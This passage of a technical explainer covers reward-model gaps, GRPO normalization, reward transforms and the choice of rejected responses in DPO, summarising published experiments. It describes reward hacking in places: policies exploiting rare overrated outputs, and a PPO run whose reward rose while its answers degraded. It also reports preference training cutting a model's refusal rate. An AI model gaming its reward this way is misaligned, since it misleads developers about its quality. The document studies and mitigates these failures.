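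Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks individually. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing either pairs of "good" responses from a smaller model or pairs of "great" responses from a stronger one. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rewards. The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, and how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B on general prompts.

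| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Agreement on high-reward pairs (%) | Agreement on low-reward pairs (%) | Policy's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

Agreement can fall below 50% because the team counted ties as errors. Refining with one great pair instead of one good pair raised the rubrics' agreement on high-reward pairs, lowered it slightly on low-reward pairs, and made the rubrics more useful for training. The last row fits the theory less well, since those rubrics produced the best policy without having the highest agreement on high-reward pairs. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't test weak negatives directly, because the low-reward pairs were ordinary samples from Qwen3-8B-Base.

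### Extreme rewards

A reward model may also make a few enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy upper tail, meaning that the chance of an extremely high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

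For example, a reward model might score a bad response 1,000 above everything else, when the starting model produces that response once in a million times. A policy that produces it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.08.

An error of the same size in the other direction does not harm the ideal policy. Suppose D makes up 1% of responses and scores 1,000 below the rest. Avoiding D also raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.01, but the developer wanted the policy to avoid D. Once the policy stops producing D, it can gain nothing more from D's low reward.

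Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two public reward models. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha roughly followed a normal distribution, with a longer tail on the low side. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, garbled text like E. Those rewards leaned slightly towards the high side. Tests for a heavy tail were ambiguous but on balance pointed to a light one.

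The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of over 13. These results are reassuring about two small, older reward models, but a light-tailed reward doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed or unrelated to quality.

### Group-normalized training

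The argument changes for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard formula for reward-model scores. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, it is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

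where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response $i$. A weak negative changes both $\bar r$ and $s$, so it affects every other response in the group.

The table uses the four reasonable answers from the earlier example, with rewards of 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2.

| Reward of the weak negative | Advantage of the best answer | Advantage of the fourth answer | Difference |
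|---|---|---|---|
| No weak negative | 1.24 | −1.40 | 2.64 |
| 0 | 0.99 | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| −3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| −20 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

With the weak negative at −20, training encourages the fourth answer almost as strongly as the best one. The policy learns from this group to avoid recipes, but learns almost nothing about which explanation of the Moon's phases is better. Even a gap of about 7, as estimated from the log-odds for D, cuts the difference in encouragement between those two answers to 0.30, roughly a quarter of its value with the weak negative at 0.

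*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one reward in a group of $G$ falls without limit, its advantage approaches $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{G-1}$. For a group of five, these limits are −2 and 0.5. The weak negative's advantage is already −1.85 when its reward is 0, so lowering the reward to −20 makes training discourage it only slightly more.

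A weak negative has less effect in a larger group. If the other answers have the same spread, a weak negative at −5 leaves a difference of 0.49 in a group of 16 and 0.91 in a group of 64. But larger groups are more likely to contain a weak negative.

A weak negative also gives all the other answers positive advantages, but these are not much use either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses groups in which every response is correct, so all the advantages are zero. Adding artificial responses with zero reward gives the correct ones a positive advantage, which grows with the number added, but the larger advantages did not improve performance.

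### Changing the normalization

One remedy is to subtract the group's mean but not divide by its standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and simpler methods with the same baseline. Without the division, the advantages of the best and fourth answers always differ by 0.8. However, when the weak negative's reward is −20, those advantages are 4.7 and 3.9 and the weak negative's is −17.3, so it still dominates the update.

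Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause problems in groups without weak negatives. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that if rewards are 0 or 1 and a group of up to 16 has mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. Continuous rewards have no such minimum, so the division can magnify trivial differences. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley–Terry reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports that when language models were trained to forecast events, the division made their stated probabilities less accurate without significantly changing how often their top choice was right.

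*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the example, the best and fourth answers then differ by 2.67 whether the weak negative scores 0 or −20. With two responses per prompt, the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 78.9% to 83.5%, close to the 84.5% that ordinary GRPO reached with eight. Those experiments scored answers to mathematics problems, so they don't show how the method handles a reward model's extreme scores.

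Extreme scores would be a problem, because the weak negative at −20 gets an advantage of −72. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting a robust centre and dividing by a common scale can't solve both problems. As a score becomes more extreme, its advantage grows without limit if the scale stays fixed, and the other advantages shrink to zero if the scale grows with the score. They instead limit each response's distance from the centre before normalizing. With the median as the centre and a limit of 1, the advantages of the best and fourth answers differ by 1.41 even with the weak negative at −20.

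A developer can get much of this benefit by setting a floor on the reward. If no response can score more than 3 below the best in its group, the difference in the example is 0.74 instead of 0.09. The floor applies only during policy training, so the reward model can keep its wider gaps.

### How often policies produce weak negatives

These effects depend on how often the policy produces weak negatives. If 1% of responses are weak negatives, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. At 10% the figure is 81%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. Higher rates are most plausible early in training, when a base model may not yet follow the prompt or end its responses properly, and with small models that get stuck repeating text. Truncation and faulty prompt formatting can also produce broken text at any stage. A developer can estimate the rate by sampling a few hundred responses and reading the lowest-scoring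 ones, though this misses weak negatives that the reward model overrates.

Training can also create weak negatives. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO). With unmodified rewards, the policy's average reward kept rising while its responses got worse. Another language model judged its responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass over the data, and the policy beat its starting model in only 0.4% of comparisons. A win rate that low corresponds to a gap of 5.6, so the policy was mostly writing weak negatives.

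This is a large-scale version of the recipe that scores 2.1. Widening the gap for mismatched responses might not have helped, because the reward model did not rate them as bad.

### Transforming the reward

Developers can also reshape the rewards before using them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a good response as one that beats a reference response to the same prompt, and use the logarithm of the probability that this happens:

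$$u=\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, in their method, Preference as Reward (PAR). The table shows both applied to the running example, with the correct answer A as the reference.

| Response | Reward relative to A | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above A | 6.9 | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| A | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | −1.1 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
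| D | −6.9 | −6.90 | 0.001 |
| D, with an extreme gap | −20 | −20.0 | 0.000 |

Both transforms flatten the top of the scale, where overrated responses do the most harm. PAR also flattens the bottom, which the log-sigmoid leaves almost unchanged. As a result, in GRPO with a reference reward of 1.5 and the weak negative at −20, PAR raises the difference in advantage between the best and fourth answers from 0.09 to 0.88, while the log-sigmoid lowers it to 0.05.

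The log-sigmoid does help when a developer adds rewards together. In the cleaning products example, the recipe beat the good answer when the helpfulness gap was 3. With the good answer as the reference for both rewards, the transformed totals are −3.1 for the recipe and −1.4 for the good answer, so the recipe's very high harmlessness score no longer makes up for its being useless.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence they tested, according to two judges. Training with the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low rewards, because the policy gains little from improving answers that are already good.

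Subtracting the reference reward was not enough by itself, and applying the log-sigmoid without that subtraction made results worse. Shen, Zhang and colleagues did improve on ordinary PPO by subtracting the average reward of several baseline responses (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, 2024). Subtraction leaves every gap and the ideal policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from steadier training.

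Fu and colleagues compared several transforms in the experiment where ordinary PPO collapsed. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
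| PAR | 70.8 |

Clipping failed, perhaps because its limits moved as the average reward rose, so limiting the reward isn't always enough. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum worked well here but is vulnerable to weak negatives. If a single response scores −20 and the maximum is 2.0, rewards of 2.0 and 1.2 become 1.00 and 0.96.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and its advantage was less clear with Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse under the unmodified reward. PAR mainly kept the policy good for longer and did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run.

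### The case for wide gaps

Razin and colleagues make the best argument against compressing rewards. They prove that training is slow when the reward variance is low, meaning the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. This holds even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

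To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment and trained five new reward models on its preferences. Across the five, the share of training prompts with comparisons of the policy's own responses ranged from 0 to 100%. They also compressed ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They put all the rewards on the same scale and used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B.

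| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 |
| Trained on other models' responses only | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100 |

The compressed version of ArmoRM improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the new reward models even raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM itself. Across the rewards the researchers tested, improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. In longer runs, the less accurate rewards stopped improving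 the policy sooner and sometimes made it worse.

Razin and colleagues suggest larger margins in reward model training as one way to increase the variance. For weak negatives, the benefit depends on how often the policy produces them. If a response has probability $q$ and its reward is $g$ below that of the other responses, which are all equal, it contributes $q(1-q)g^2$ to the variance. With a gap of 7, a response that the policy produces 1% of the time contributes 0.49, about five times the variance among the four reasonable answers in the GRPO example. A response produced once in a million times contributes 0.00005.

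A wide gap can therefore help training remove weak negatives faster while they are still common. If training doesn't rescale the rewards, the initial push against a weak negative is proportional to its gap, so a gap of 7 gives 3.5 times the push of a gap of 2. GRPO cancels this benefit by dividing by the standard deviation. With or without rescaling, the extra variance teaches the policy only to avoid weak negatives, not to choose A over C.

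Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also raises the variance, but it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Judging by their table, training on comparisons of the policy's own responses is a better option. It gave twice the variance of training on other models' responses, and higher accuracy on the responses the policy produces.

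## Weak negatives as rejected responses in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so widening the reward gap directly changes the probabilities of the responses. Mismatched responses make poor rejected responses in DPO because the model rarely generates them, and lowering their probability further can disturb the probabilities of other responses. Clearly worse responses that the model generated itself are a better choice.

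### The reward inside DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ideal policy in reinforcement learning, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap. The remaining term is the implicit reward, and DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss:

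$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

A gap of $g$ means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{g/\beta}$, so a gap of zero means the odds haven't changed. Suppose the starting model answers the Moon question with A 60% of the time and with the rice instructions, D, once in a million times. The odds of A over D are already 600,000 to 1, but the gap is zero. Reaching a gap of 6.9 at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply those odds by about $10^{30}$. A separate reward model needs a gap to rank D below A. In direct preference optimization, the starting model already avoids D, but the loss depends only on how much the odds change.

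Every pair therefore starts with the same push of 0.5, however bad the rejected response is, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. As with a reward model, the push weakens as the gap grows, but the probabilities must change a lot before it weakens much. When the gap reaches 5, the log-odds between the two responses have moved by 50 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 500 at $\beta=0.01$.

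### Certain preferences and a finite target

If a response never wins a comparison, its optimal reward gap is infinite, as with a reward model. In DPO, its optimal probability is therefore zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds for any $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model has no effect on the solution.

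The problem extends beyond weak negatives. If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, three judgments will all favour it about half the time. Most datasets have one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection, because in practice it underfits and its rewards stay finite.

They showed the problem with three possible actions and one comparison of each pair, in which the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO ended up always choosing the first action, however strong the penalty was.

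Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the log-odds have moved by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, so training moves them back if they go further. Multiplying this shift by $\tau$ gives a reward gap of one half.

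If the same two responses are judged many times and the rejected one wins a share $p$ of the judgments, the best gap becomes $(1-2p)/2$. The table compares the two methods at $\beta=\tau=0.1$.

| Win rate of the rejected response | DPO gap | Change in odds | IPO gap | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (C) | 1.1 | × 59,000 | 0.25 | × 12 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | × 3.5 billion | 0.40 | × 55 |
| 0.001 (D) | 6.9 | × 10³⁰ | 0.50 | × 147 |
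| 0 | No limit | No limit | 0.50 | × 148 |

IPO puts D only twice as far below A as it puts C, the Earth's-shadow answer. When each pair has only one label, it gives C and D the same target. That target suits D, which needs no further push, but may not be enough for C. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO ranks every pair correctly only if its margin is large enough to overcome the starting model's preferences. If the starting model wrote C 1,000 times as often as A, multiplying the odds of A over C by 148 would still leave C about seven times as likely.

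IPO also controls only the ratio of the two probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. DPO has the same weakness. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 6.9 could come from lowering D's log-probability by 69 and leaving A's unchanged, or from lowering D's by 89 and A's by 20, which would make the correct answer about 500 million times less likely. The loss is the same in both cases, and the probability removed goes to responses outside the pair.

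### Pushing down improbable responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training lowers the probability of an output that was already improbable, the output that was already most likely gains the most probability.

The effect follows from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of word $j$ reduces that word's score by $\eta(1-p_j)$ and raises the score of every other word $k$ by $\eta p_k$, so likely words get the largest increases. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta=1$ for a choice among four words.

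| Word | Before (%) | After pushing down word 4 (%) | After pushing down word 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 20.3 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

When training pushes down word 4, that word loses less than one percentage point of probability, but word 1 gains nine. Nearly all of that gain comes from words 2 and 3, which are not in the training pair. When training pushes down word 2 instead, most of word 1's gain comes from word 2.

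DPO also raises the chosen response, which cancels the squeeze where both responses continue the same text. At the first word of A and D, the two steps together raise the score of A's word, lower the score of D's word, and leave all other scores unchanged. Once the responses diverge, nothing offsets the push on the rejected one. In D that push is fairly weak, because "water" is likely after "Rinse the rice, add the", so $1-p_j$ is small. In the garbled response, E, almost every word is improbable, so the push is stronger. E should therefore cause more squeezing than D, though this is a deduction from the formula and not a measured result.

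The network uses the same weights for all text, so the damage can spread to other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that under DPO the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response fall over time, and that the model repeats itself more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that read images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives". It argues that these negatives have a small loss but that DPO often doesn't reduce their gradient enough.

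*3D-Properties* (2024) describes the lost probability as dispersing onto unseen responses. This can be consistent with squeezing, which moves probability onto the model's most likely output, since that output may well be missing from the training pairs.

### Pairs that are too similar

The chosen response can also lose probability when the rejected one is too similar to it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call any drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

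They trace the effect to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. Their similarity score, CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_c,h_r\rangle-\lVert h_c\rVert^2,$$

and higher scores mean more similar pairs. If $h_c$ is (4, 0), a rejected response at (3, 1) scores −4 and an unrelated one at (0, 4) scores −16. The score picks out the training pairs that contribute most to displacement, so a developer can remove them.

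A mismatched response such as D should score low, so it carries little of this risk, while a copy of A with one typo would score high. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and displacement as a single phenomenon, and they do share a symptom. But the two explanations give reasons to avoid opposite kinds of pair, which suggests choosing rejected responses between a near-copy of the chosen response and an answer the model would never give.

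### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. From each set they took seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then used DPO to train each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

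The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was always the highest scorer.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 SD below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
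| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 SD above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 SD above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Rejected responses with rewards two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. Using a rejected response that was too good hurt performance much more than using one that was too bad. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, anything from the mean down to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well.

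The team also tried targets of three and four standard deviations below the mean and got about the same results as with the lowest scorer. These results add little, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is on average only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to a target of four is nearly always the lowest scorer.

It is less clear why rejecting the lowest scorer does worse. Pairs of the highest and lowest scorers reached the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers. They also argue that the wide difference in ArmoRM's scores saturates the DPO loss. However, that loss uses the implicit reward instead of ArmoRM's scores, and the implicit reward is zero for every response at the start of training. ArmoRM's scores also have a standard deviation of less than 0.01 in the plotted examples, which is too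 small to saturate a logistic function. Squeezing could also explain the result, but the study didn't test it.

The paper's practical recipe is to pair the highest scorer of as many samples as possible, as the chosen response, with the lowest scorer of five random samples, as the rejected response. With 400 samples for the chosen response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% this way, compared with 42.0% when the rejected response was the lowest scorer of 400.

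### Similar pairs, dissimilar pairs and label errors

Studies give conflicting advice on how similar the two responses should be. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used the similarity of the responses' embeddings to select pairs before they were labelled, calling the most similar pair for a prompt "hard" and the least similar "easy". Models trained with DPO on dissimilar pairs had wider gaps on test data and a better win rate in dialogue. *REAL* attributes this to fewer labelling errors, since annotators find it easier to judge responses that clearly differ.

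An "easy" pair in this sense need not contain a weak negative, because two very different answers to the same prompt may be equally good. On a collection of Reddit replies, the team got the best pairs by splitting the replies to each post into two clusters and taking the most typical reply from each, rather than by choosing the most extreme pairs.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, favour pairs that differ a lot in quality and little in anything else. Their score is

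$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12}{e+d+1},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in a reward model's scores, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $d$ is the absolute difference in their log-probabilities under the starting model. Across their training sets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The reward difference alone had a correlation of 0.43.

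They then used the score to choose new pairs from existing responses. The length-corrected win rate rose in all six comparisons, with gains ranging from almost zero to 4.5 points. The largest gains came where the new method also had more responses to choose from than the old one, so they overstate the benefit of the score. When the team left the reward difference out of the score, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, which confirms that similarity alone does not make a pair useful.

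DCRM is a poor guide when the two responses are nearly identical. In the running example, if C and D are each about 20 edits from A and the starting model makes the typo once in 1,000 times, DCRM is about 0.012 for A against C, 0.015 for A against D, and 0.054 for A against its copy with a typo. The last pair scores by far the highest, although it is the kind most likely to cause displacement. The pairs that Huang and Goyal selected were much less alike, differing by 339 to 458 edits on average.

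This also makes the conflict with *REAL* smaller than it looks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling errors, which are most common when responses are similar. Huang and Goyal had a reward model's scores for every response, so they could require a clear difference in quality.

The same study shows that labelling pairs by their source can harm training. One dataset paired responses from Gemma-2-9B with responses from the weaker Mistral-7B. LLaMA-3.2-1B's win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0% when a reward model picked the winner of each pair, but fell to 10.3% when Gemma's response was always labelled the winner. The trained models had picked up differences in style, such as Gemma's more frequent use of emojis.

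### Wider margins and fewer pairs

Tsai and colleagues studied Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly samples responses from the current model, has another model rate them, and trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five responses from the Llama model and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The team varied the minimum difference in rating between the chosen and rejected responses.

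| Minimum difference | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Pairs | Win rate against GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 148,764 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 55,402 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 24,926 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 13,575 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 1,815 | 38.1 |

The length-corrected win rate barely moved, even though the rejected responses went from mediocre to very poor. But the number of pairs also fell by a factor of 82, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of quality. Very poor rejected responses may improve the model more per pair, which would offset the smaller number of pairs. Or it may be that neither quality nor quantity matters much in this range.

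Another experiment in the study gives some support to the second explanation. When the team varied the number of samples per prompt, the average rating of the rejected responses stayed at about 3.4 while the number of pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819. The win rate again changed by only about two points. These 2024 experiments had one training run per setting, so a difference of that size could be chance.

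The result doesn't clearly contradict Xiao and colleagues. Their test of quality is cleaner because they kept one pair per prompt in every condition, and the penalty they found for the lowest-scoring response was under one point for one of their four models.

Labelling by source did harm here too. In a separate set of runs, the win rate was 43.9% when either model's response could be labelled as preferred. It was 35.2% when GPT-4o's response was always labelled as preferred, even if GPT-4o had rated the other response higher.

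### Random wrong answers

Rejected responses can also be uninformative without being especially bad. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained three models on questions from US medical licensing exams. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct answer and the rejected response was a random wrong option from the same question. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the correct answer and uses no rejected response. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer.

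| Model | Before training (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning for the two models that started out stronger, but better for Llama, the weakest. Tanna and Jindal suggest that a model learns little from a random wrong answer it can already rule out. Even for Llama the benefit is uncertain, because its score on a second measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was slightly lower with DPO.

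The study doesn't establish that random selection was the cause, because it includes no DPO run with more carefully chosen wrong answers, and each DPO result comes from a single run. Tanna and Jindal credit Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with predicting that randomly selected negatives would degrade DPO, but that paper's argument applies to preferences that look certain, regardless of how the rejected response was chosen.

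These wrong options are closer to C than to D. A wrong antibiotic is still an answer to a question about antibiotics.

### Bad answers and answers to other questions

None of these experiments used mismatched responses. Xiao and colleagues' lowest-scoring responses and those that GPT-4o rated below 1 were all attempts at the prompt. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) does contrast responses across different prompts. RRM's shuffled responses were used only to train the reward model, not in the DPO stage that followed.

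A bad response that the model wrote itself is evidence of a fault in the model, such as inventing facts or ignoring instructions, and lowering the response's probability can remove that fault. D is bad in a way that the model already avoids, and it differs from A in almost every word, so the pair gives little indication of what made A good.

Results for reward models don't carry over directly to DPO. A reward model has to score whatever responses it receives, and it may score responses like D badly if it was trained without any. A language model trained with DPO only has to generate good responses, and it already gives most others a low probability before DPO begins.

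### Practical choices

For DPO, a developer should sample several responses from the current model and use the lowest-scoring of about five as the rejected response. Extra samples are better used to find a good chosen response. If the developer has hundreds of samples, a reasonable default is to reject a response that scores between one and two standard deviations below the mean. Rejecting an average response is safer than rejecting one of the best.

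Mismatched responses belong in the training data of the reward model that ranks these samples. If the language model sometimes answers the wrong question, its own off-topic responses are better rejected examples than shuffled ones. The developer should remove garbled or truncated text before pairing, as Tsai and colleagues did with certain degenerate strings. If the model often produces such text, the developer should look for a formatting error or add supervised training before using DPO.

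Near-copies need the same care. CHES can find them, and a simple edit distance will catch the most obvious ones. Each source should supply both chosen and rejected responses, with a reward model or an annotator judging each pair, so that the language model can't learn to imitate one source's style.

During training, the developer should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately on held-out pairs, because the DPO gap can keep growing while both probabilities fall. If the chosen responses become much less likely, the developer can stop earlier, remove the pairs whose two responses are most similar, or lower the learning rate. Switching to IPO limits the gap but doesn't prevent both probabilities from falling.

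Anyone comparing margins should keep the number of pairs and training steps the same, and tune the learning rate first. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, the choice between two learning rates changed the win rate against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points, while varying the margin across its whole range changed the win rate against GPT-4o by 2.4 points.
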